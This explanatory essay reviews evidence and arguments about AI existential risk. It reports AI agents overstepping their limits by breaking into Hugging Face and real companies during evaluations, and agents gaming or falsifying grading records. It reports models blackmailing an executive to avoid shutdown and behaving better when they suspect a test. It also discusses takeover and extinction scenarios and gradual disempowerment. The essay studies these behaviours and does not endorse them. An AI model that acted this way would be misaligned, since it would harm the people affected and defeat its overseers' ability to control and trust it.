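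Correcting the grader can also backfire. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which developers accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before it answers or acts. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The fall therefore did not show that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

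Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

### Blackmail in a fictional office

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested what models would do when they faced replacement. Each model controlled an email account at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. The company's new direction also conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In control runs with no goal conflict and no threat of replacement, none of the models blackmailed him.

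Those models are now old, and Gemini 4 Argon's clean result suggests that newer ones can avoid some misbehavior of this kind. But the tests were different, and a clean result is hard to interpret because a model may behave better when it concludes that it is being tested. In the 2025 experiment, when the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test.

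Critics doubt that such experiments show much about what models would do elsewhere. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare them with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed films of a chimpanzee called Nim, he found that the teachers had unwittingly prompted many of its signs. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, read human abilities into animals' behaviour and lacked a clear theory to test, and that research on AI "scheming" has the same faults.

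The blackmail experiment is open to a similar complaint. Lynch and colleagues put a secret, a deadline and a threat into a handful of emails and left the model few ways to pursue its goal other than blackmail. Language models learn from a lot of fiction, so the model may simply have continued the story in the obvious direction. The researchers acknowledged that the scenario was artificial and that they knew of no such case in real use.

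A defender can answer that contrived tests have a legitimate purpose. Car makers crash cars into concrete walls to find out what breaks, without needing to know how often drivers hit walls. Similarly, the 96% result shows that a model can produce blackmail under pressure, but it can't be used to estimate how often that will happen in offices.

The reward-seeking study also avoids some of the critics' complaints. It compares the behavior of copies of one model that learned different things about the grader, so the result doesn't depend on whether a machine has beliefs in the human sense. The excerpts of o3's reasoning that Højmark and colleagues published are more vivid, but the researchers label them cherry-picked.

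### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 incidents answer part of the criticism, because nobody had designed them as tests of misbehaviour. The first to be disclosed was fairly minor. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company had told an internal model to post the results of an experiment only on its internal Slack, but the rules of the public benchmark the model was working on called for posting them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour getting around its restrictions and published the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, paused access to the model after this and similar failures, and restored limited access once it had added monitoring of whole sessions.

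The next day, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program to obtain a secret code. OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards in its public products because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

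Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available.

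OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also copied some private test material into a public dataset and, days later, gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

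The attack had slowed by 12 July, partly because many agents, including its main coordinators, had reached the end of their runs. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the activity on its systems and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI began stopping the remaining runs on 19 July, after its own security alert, and linked the runs to the break-in the next day. It then locked away the research model and delayed its most advanced training runs.

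OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. In late May, about seven weeks before the company stopped the runs, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI also had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not use it on these evaluations. The company later concluded that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

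The trouble seems to have started with impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents soon found a way to obtain the secret codes without doing the tasks properly. But they concluded from a public description of the test that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes, which OpenAI's version did not do. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents' effort went into fooling this check, and that the hundreds of agents that broke into the company Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

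This closely resembles what Højmark and colleagues measured in the laboratory. The agents acted on information about the grader rather than on their instructions, and in this case the information was wrong.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In all three, Claude models were asked to break into a fictional organisation and retrieve a piece of secret information. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

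In the most damaging case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It did this in four runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it in the hour or so before the library removed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to get into a security firm's database. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application, but stopped when it identified the target as real.

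In July, Anthropic considered these cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. In September, after investigating further and finding a fourth incident, Anthropic revised its assessment to describe two kinds of misalignment: recklessness, and biased reasoning in which the models explained away evidence they should have taken seriously.

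Part of the evidence for bias came from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each computer response from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the responses to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that judgment in its written reasoning for only about 1%. Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with a reminder to stay within the task. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if three turns of its own activity came in between. Telling it unambiguously that the target was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route.

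Anthropic then recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. That was true this time, so the 30% rate may not apply to real systems.

In August the UK AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that deliberately gave it access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions the case.

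### Did the tests invite it?

The models attacked computers because that was their assigned task. Anthropic's prompts also set no limits on where to look, and Anthropic believes that clear limits might have prevented its incidents. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how an assistant would behave when asked to book a flight. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

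The invitation explains less of the agents' behavior in OpenAI's case. OpenAI's instructions limited the agents to one specified weakness in one program, and some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task, then joined in. Other agents refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". These differences suggest that the task alone did not determine what the agents did.

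The critics' warning about describing AI in human terms also applies here. The agents used words such as "swarm" and "collective", but these overstate their unity, because the agents also obstructed one another's work. Anthropic admitted in September that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. Wijk and colleagues had too many records to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although it was one of the models under investigation. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

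These doubts apply more to explanations of the incidents than to the basic facts. Hugging Face's staff found intruders in their servers, however we explain the agents' reasoning.

### From a break-in to a takeover

The experiments and incidents show that training can give AI agents aims their developers did not intend, and that agents sometimes act on these aims outside the laboratory. This only partly supports Carlsmith's third premise, about the difficulty of building systems that don't seek power, because an agent that seeks reward does not necessarily seek power.

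The evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis is mixed. Agents working on a wide range of tasks collected passwords, access and computing resources, some of them for the group's use instead of their own tasks. This is roughly what the thesis predicts, but it also predicts that agents will try to survive, and Wijk and colleagues describe agents that deliberately crashed or ended their own runs to gain information for others. This doesn't refute the thesis, because an agent might sacrifice itself if its aim was for the group to succeed, but it shows that self-preservation was not every agent's overriding aim.

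A takeover would also require the agents to keep going after people tried to stop them. The attack on Hugging Face faded as runs ended, and the agents depended throughout on computers that people could switch off. Anthropic found no sign that the models in its incidents had goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight. In OpenAI's case, some agents falsified parts of their own records, mostly to fool the automatic scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

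The damage was also far below the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and the companies could repair it. We can't tell from this whether similar behaviour in a more capable system would lead to permanent disempowerment. These agents failed to gain lasting control, but a stronger system might be able to hide its actions from people or keep running without their computers.

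## Could machines kill every human being?

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in Prague in 1921 and introduced the word "robot", artificial workers revolt and kill everyone on Earth except one builder. Bostrom warned in 2002 that stories like this create a "good-story bias", in which people find a scenario realistic if they have met it in films and novels, and so overestimate dramatic dangers and underestimate dull ones. Many films show heroes fighting off robot warriors, but Bostrom thought it might be much more likely that humanity would die out suddenly, with no warning and nobody to take its place, which hardly any films show.

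His warning is a reason to doubt a war against robot armies, but not to dismiss extinction because such armies seem silly. Some scenarios that safety researchers describe deserve the same suspicion, because a cunning superintelligence also makes a good villain.

Killing every human being would be physically much harder than killing most of them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports two warnings from September 2026 that were worded differently on this point. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "AI could kill all humans". Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that "most people could die" if humanity permanently lost control of a superintelligence.

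### The last hundredth of one per cent

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon studied whether AI could kill every human being at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, and published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Vermeer (2025) explained in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people were too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed.

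They then tried to disprove their hypothesis by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. One convincing scenario would have refuted the hypothesis, but finding none among these three kinds of threat would not have proved it, since there might be others.

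Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. The table extends his arithmetic, assuming a world population of 8.2 billion.

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |

Where the survivors are matters as much as how many there are. Those most likely to survive would probably be people in remote places or in communities that had cut themselves off, and they would still have their neighbours, tools and food supplies. If the 8,200 survivors in the last row were instead scattered at random, a city of ten million would have about ten of them, and they might never meet anyone from another city. People in remote or isolated communities would also be the hardest to reach, so each further step towards killing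 everyone would be harder than the last.

### What RAND found

The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them. Even if an AI launched them all, Vermeer expects that some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

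Bostrom was less confident in 2002, when he ranked nuclear war second among the sudden ways humanity could end. He was unsure whether people living in Stone Age conditions would be any more resilient than other animal species. He also worried that a future arms race could produce larger arsenals than the Cold War did, whereas RAND's finding is about the weapons that exist now.

The team could not determine whether a pathogen was likely to cause extinction, and could not rule it out. Communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger. An AI would then have to find and kill them while the people who maintained its equipment were also dying.

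Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people would move to places that were still habitable, even if that meant the poles. The RAND team judged that deliberate heating on a far larger scale could in principle leave nowhere on Earth for people to live. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes their conclusion that this was "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The team added that AI's role in it was unclear.

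The study's findings are less reassuring than its original hypothesis. Of the three threats, the team dismissed one, left one open and accepted one as physically possible. Vermeer concludes that extinction by AI would be very hard to bring about but that the possibility isn't absurd. He still opposes stopping AI development because he thinks people would lose large benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature on the possible causes, also concludes that extinction may seem unlikely but that nobody can rule it out.

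### Four capabilities

According to Vermeer, none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that create the threat, and the ability both to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing and to keep running without people to maintain it. The team concluded that an AI lacking any of these would fail. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that had them all, perhaps without meaning to.

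The first requirement is the most open to question. It makes sense for the threats the team studied, which someone would have to exploit deliberately. But Bostrom's calculating machine would kill people without aiming at extinction, and an economy of machines that kept expanding across the planet might do the same. An AI that killed people this way would not have to meet the first requirement, but it would depend heavily on the fourth.

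The four capabilities also overlap, so the need for each one is not a separate safeguard. An AI that could run mines, power stations and factories by itself would already control many physical systems and need much less help from people.

Today's systems are far from having all four. Even the agents that broke into Hugging Face needed people to maintain the computers they ran on. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios adds that to do so, AI systems would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown.

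### No hurry

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, replied that RAND had set the wrong test. It argued that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want, but show enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. The Netherlands surrendered after the bombing, which killed about 1,150 people in a country of 9 million. By the Observatory's calculation, killing about 0.01% of the Dutch was enough to take control of the country, whereas RAND's hypothetical disease kills 99.99% of people without ending humanity.

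If an AI had taken control in a similar way and wanted everyone dead, it could use any method and take centuries, because the survivors could no longer organise a defence. So although many people would survive a first attack, this does not prove that humanity would be safe.

Rotterdam is a weaker precedent than the ratio suggests. The Dutch surrendered to a German army that was already in the country and could occupy it, and an AI without soldiers or robots would have no equivalent force. Most Dutch people also expected to survive the surrender. People who expected extermination would have had much less reason to give up. However, the occupation also shows how much easier it is to kill people once you control them. Over the next few years, the occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, and they relied on Dutch officials, police and railway workers to do it. Allied armies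 from outside the country ended the occupation after five years, but there would be no outside forces to intervene if an AI controlled the whole world.

The Observatory also objects that RAND considered only three kinds of threat, although a mind far cleverer than RAND's researchers might think of others. This does limit what the study can show, but the objection is hard to test because nobody can check whether an unspecified method would work. The Observatory concedes that calculations could do little to prove or disprove such a scenario.

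RAND's team imagined an AI that attacks while people are still free to isolate themselves, investigate and fight back, whereas the Observatory imagines one that has already taken control. The Observatory's conclusion therefore depends on the AI being able to take control and keep it. The AI would also have to want everyone dead at some point. Having plenty of time would not give it a reason to want that, and philosophers dispute whether instrumental convergence would.

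The survivors could still die out over time, even if nobody was hunting them. RAND's team accepted that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people had survived to rebuild. If the survivors faced a 1% chance of dying out each year (an invented figure), they would have about an even chance of lasting 69 years. The risk should fall as they recovered, but an AI could keep them too weak to recover.

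### Who would run the power stations?

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, robots kill all but one human, then find that they cannot make more robots because someone has burned the only instructions and the survivor doesn't know them. A real AI that killed its human workforce would have a similar problem. RAND's team expected that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down", as quoted in The Sociable.

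In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, tries to define what an AI would need to survive without people. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human being suddenly died. An AI that killed everyone before reaching this point would also destroy itself, although a mistaken or reckless one might do so anyway.

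Electricity would be the first difficulty. Power stations need fuel, and both the stations and the power lines need repairs. Existing chips might last for years, but replacing them would require quartz from mines, purified silicon, the machines that etch circuits into it, and the parts that keep those machines working. Each of these depends on other industries. Cotra guesses that AI now needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, but nobody has mapped the whole supply chain.

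In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debates that question with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots. Lee argues that much of the necessary knowledge is in people's heads. If everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left only the machines and the textbooks, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because workers know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AI to do such work because automating it is profitable, and that more capable systems could learn what was missing by experiment.

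Lee also thinks the last few tasks would be the hardest to automate. A robot may do 99% of a job and still need a person to fetch a box of parts, climb a telephone pole or crawl under a floor. Suppose AI depends on 30 million people today. Automating 99% of their work would still leave work for 300,000 people. To reduce that to 1,000, machines would have to do about 99.997% of the work. The remaining jobs would also be spread around the world, since someone would have to be at a mine in Chile, for example, when its machinery broke down.

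An AI could keep some people alive to do work that robots could not yet do. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do, so they need little expertise. Lee thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, if people put up with it, though he hopes they would not. Their labour would protect them only until the AI had built robots to replace them, and an AI in no hurry could wait until then to kill everyone.

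### Robots in late 2026

Factories used a record five million robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). Many are arms that stay in one place and repeat the same few movements. Companies also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots that year, most often to move goods, IFR (2026) reports. These machines can replace a lot of labour, but they rely on people to install them, bring them parts and repair them.

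Humanoid robots could in principle take over the jobs in between, because they can use spaces and tools designed for people. Nobody knows exactly how many there are, and estimates of shipments in the first half of 2026 vary widely. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists two worldwide estimates, 19,100 and just over 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped more than 30,000. The research company IDC put the world total at nearly 25,000, an increase of 432% (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). Another Chinese industry report gave more than 40,000 for China alone (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*).

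Shipment figures do not show how many of these robots do useful work. The report that Tao and Zhang cover describes "routine deployment", while *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) describes makers putting robots to work on trial factory lines. Cotra is more optimistic about robots than Lee, but both think humanoids are not yet very useful.

Lee and Cotra disagree about why. Lee blames the robots' hardware. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, and the human hand has far better touch sensors and finer control than the robots now on sale. The roboticist Rodney Brooks goes further, according to Clara Collier, who interviewed Lee and Cotra. He argues that engineers lack even the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot to use one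 properly. Cotra suspects that software is the larger obstacle, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. She points to a recent advance at Google DeepMind, whose robots could cope with small changes in their surroundings. If she is right, better AI could make many existing robots more useful without changes to their hardware.

Durability may matter as much as dexterity. Suppose makers ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double production every year. By the end of 2036 they would have built about 100 million. If each robot wore out after a week of work, fewer than a million would be working at any one time that year, far short of the tens of millions of people they would have to replace in Cotra's guess. Lee uses the example of a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week. A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts.

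Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty, and his median estimate is fifty years. He bases this partly on a company whose delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere when he saw them six years earlier. The robots worked well and the company grew, but they are still not everywhere. His examples are good evidence that working technology can take years to spread, but weaker evidence about a period in which AI does much of the engineering, as Cotra expects. Even a faster designer, though, would have to wait for factories to be built and for motors to wear out in tests. Cotra also thinks a superintelligence might bypass ordinary robots by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves, but Lee doubts this would be quick.

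An AI might not have to build its workforce in secret. *The industrial explosion* describes robot factories that build more and better robot factories, and argues that the incentives to create them will be huge because cheap physical labour could relieve hunger and disease. Companies and governments could therefore supply the fourth of RAND's capabilities openly and for good reasons. Cotra wants someone to work out how many people the AI industry still needs and track the number as it falls. Once it reaches the thousands or hundreds, she warns, an AI might get by with a small group of coerced or willing helpers.

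## Can AI cause an existential catastrophe without extinction?

An AI that still needed human workers, or had no reason to kill anyone, could take control of the world and leave most people alive. Humanity could also lose its long-term prospects even if no AI seized control. A dictator could use obedient AI to hold power for ever, civilisation could collapse and never recover, or people could gradually hand decisions over to AI until they could no longer take them back. Each of these outcomes would be existential only if it were permanent, and most of the disagreement is about whether it would be.

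### Rulers nobody can remove

Carlsmith's argument about takeover ends with nearly all of humanity permanently losing power, but people would not necessarily live badly. An AI might let them live because it needed their labour, because its makers had given it some concern for them, or because they weren't in its way. As with the bloodless takeover in the first section, whether this would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on how much a comfortable life without control is worth.

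Human rulers could also cause such a catastrophe by using AI to make a dictatorship permanent. Dictatorships have ended because the ruler died, soldiers refused orders, crowds filled the streets or a foreign army arrived. In August 1991, for example, a coup in Moscow failed within three days, partly because members of an elite security unit would not storm the parliament building. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces. AI could replace those people, and it could help a government predict protests and stop them before they grew. AI systems might also keep enforcing a ruler's instructions after his death, and a regime that controlled the whole world would have no foreign enemies.

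But a dictator who relied on AI in this way would need it to obey for centuries, through every upgrade and every dispute over who commands it. He would have to solve the same alignment problem that worries AI developers. If he failed, the AI might take control of the world, or his regime might collapse. A very long dictatorship therefore seems easier to achieve than a permanent one.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

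Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that an existential catastrophe from AI might develop gradually, with no clear date even in hindsight. On what she calls the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing control, kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects. On the accumulative hypothesis, many less severe disruptions weaken society over a long period, until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

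In the decisive case, one system is connected to every important part of society, and each gain in power helps it make the next. In the accumulative case, many AI systems are each connected to only some parts of society. Their effects start small and local but interact. For example, disinformation can change an election, the new government can weaken financial regulation, and a financial crisis can make people more receptive to disinformation. None of these systems has to be superintelligent or seek power.

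Researchers have tended to treat disinformation, biased decisions and the loss of privacy separately from existential risk. If Kasirzadeh is right, these harms could contribute to an existential catastrophe, even though none of them would be one by itself.

### A perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2035. She calls it "perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of the harms involved. In it, AI runs much of daily life, and household devices such as mirrors and refrigerators constantly exchange data.

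| Harm | What happens by 2035 | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | People can hardly tell fabricated videos from real ones, and propagandists tailor messages to each person | Agreement about basic facts |
| Insecurity | Criminals link household devices into networks that can attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens | Infrastructure and public health |
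| Surveillance and erosion of trust | Governments, including democratic ones, monitor their citizens constantly, and people censor themselves | Trust in government and the media |
| Economic destabilisation | AI helps to create deceptive financial products, and trading programs amplify sudden price swings | Markets and savings |
| Rights infringement | Automated profiling singles people out, often without explanation | People's ability to expose and correct abuses |

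Society copes with each of these until an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts interrupt essential services, and already unstable financial markets crash. Riots follow. Governments need people to believe official information and cooperate, but years of fabricated news and spying have left many people unwilling to do either. Small errors in AI systems grow worse under the strain and disrupt hospitals and communications. Countries are too busy with their own emergencies to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

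Earlier harms can make a later attack much more dangerous, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a blackout leads to a general breakdown only if four protections all fail: backup power, emergency payments, trusted public information and help from abroad. If each has an independent 10% chance of failing, all four fail in one blackout out of 10,000. If years of smaller harms raise each chance to 50%, all four fail in one out of 16. The same attack is then 625 times as likely to cause a breakdown.

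Kasirzadeh gives a better explanation of how a shock could spread than of why the damage would be permanent. She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected. Her example is Covid-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. But the world recovered from the worst of that disruption, so the example doesn't show that interconnection would make a collapse irreversible.

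The harms in her story also have opposing effects. Constant surveillance tends to strengthen a government's control, while broken infrastructure and distrust tend to weaken it, so the same trends might produce a police state in one country and disorder in another. Kasirzadeh accepts that her hypothesis needs more support and proposes computer simulations of how the harms interact. Until somebody builds and tests these simulations, nobody can say how likely such a sequence is.

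### Recovering from a collapse

People who lived through a collapse would have strong reasons to rebuild. Farming arose independently in several parts of the world. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and the population recovered within about two hundred years. Survivors of a modern collapse would also have scrap metal, domesticated crops and books, and they would know that vaccines and electric motors are possible.

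Survivors would also have a long time to recover. If a disaster killed 99% of humanity and the surviving population then grew by 0.5% a year, it would return to its former size in a little over 900 years. At 0.1% a year, it would take about 4,600 years. Either delay would be terrible to live through, but both are short compared with the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed. Recovery is therefore the default expectation, although no historical case involved industry collapsing everywhere at once.

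Something would have to block recovery repeatedly or permanently. Bostrom's suggestions included exhausted resources and small groups that kept the knowledge to bring civilisation down. AI could also cause people to lose skills. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in abilities that AI is about to take over. After decades of this, perhaps few survivors would have run a power station without AI, and the manuals might be on computers that no longer worked. That would slow rebuilding but probably wouldn't prevent it, because people first worked these things out without manuals.

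A hostile AI that survived the collapse would be a more serious obstacle. A nuclear winter ends by itself, but the AI could break up every settlement that grew large enough to threaten it. But to do this for centuries, it would have to be self-sufficient, in Cotra's sense, before the collapse destroyed most of the world's industry.

Sienicki and Sienicki observe that failing to recover by a particular date does not prove that a collapse is permanent, so even a very long dark age would not prove it.

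### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that markets, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present partly because they depend on people to function, and that AI could remove this dependence. In the resulting scenario, which they call gradual disempowerment, there may be no collapse to recover from. The economy could be growing quickly, and every AI system could be doing what its operator asked.

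People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence because the institutions depend on them as workers and customers. A cup of coffee, for example, gets made because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and because customers have earned the money to buy it. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their main income, and businesses would have less reason to make what those people wanted.

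Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives even autocrats a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-powered state to a rentier state, whose government lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. Culture also depends on people, so a belief that ruins those who hold it tends to disappear along with their communities. If AI systems can spread such a belief by themselves, it could survive without healthy believers.

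Competition could push everyone to hand decisions to AI even if nobody wanted the result. A company that has a person approve every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human officers in charge may fear a rival with faster machines. Rising wages would not mean that the danger had passed. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow while people are still needed for some tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

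The result could be relative or absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the world. Suppose people own the whole economy today, their wealth grows by 5% a year and the economy grows by 20%. After twenty years, they are about 2.7 times as rich but own only 7% of the economy. In the absolute case, people can't meet their basic needs, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

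Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on one institution to protect people from another could shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government instead of the labour market, at a time when the government needs them less than ever.

### Who would lose power?

The researcher Tom Davidson accepts parts of this argument but doubts that everyone would be disempowered. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he points out that people would still own companies, land and shares after wages disappeared. If AI systems had no right to keep what they earned, all the income would go to human owners. Those owners could have AI invest it for them, and as customers, they would still influence what culture AI produced.

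Davidson concludes that a small group would probably become extremely powerful while most people lost their influence. He finds it hard to see how that group would then lose control too. A few dozen people would run the leading governments and AI companies, and their AI systems, if truthful, would warn them if they were about to lose control. He guesses that all humans losing power despite reliable alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

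Defenders of the argument can reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. People who lose their savings today can usually go back to work, but they could not if AI had replaced human workers. People can also keep formal authority after losing real power. British tax collectors still work for "His Majesty", who has no say in how the government spends the money. But this example also counts against the argument, because English kings noticed they were losing power, and it took a civil war, an execution and a revolution in the seventeenth century to remove much of it.

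If Davidson is right, the gradual path is less likely to end in a world without human rulers and more likely to end in a permanent oligarchy. That is not much more comforting, because if a few hundred people controlled the world for good, the other eight billion would still be permanently disempowered. The gradual path could then have the same result as the AI-backed dictatorship, without a coup.

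He also argues that people could deal with gradual disempowerment as it emerged, when they would understand it better and have AI to help them. This depends on how gradual it is. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* warns that "gradual" here means slower than a sudden takeover, and that the process might take only a few years. The essay calls gradual disempowerment a "Phase 2" problem, one that remains after developers have solved alignment and prevented catastrophic misuse.

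Davidson's most basic objection is that handing decisions to AI may be good, because people are often selfish and badly informed, and a well-aligned AI might carry out their wishes better than they could. He is right that delegation is different from loss of control. A patient who lets a surgeon operate gives up a decision and is better off for it. But the patient can choose another surgeon next time, and a permanent handover to AI would remove that choice.

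Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing societies that move towards disaster with little resistance. He argues that the feedback loops in their accounts only make things worse, whereas real people reinterpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds under different governments, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

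Resistance makes a smooth decline less plausible, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The Luddites lost. The screenwriters were able to win limits on the use of AI because the studios still needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of leverage. Resistance is therefore most likely to work while employers and governments still depend on the people resisting. Jedlička adds that the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause serious conflict before the technology arrives, and such a conflict could be very destructive without being permanent.

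### How would anyone know?

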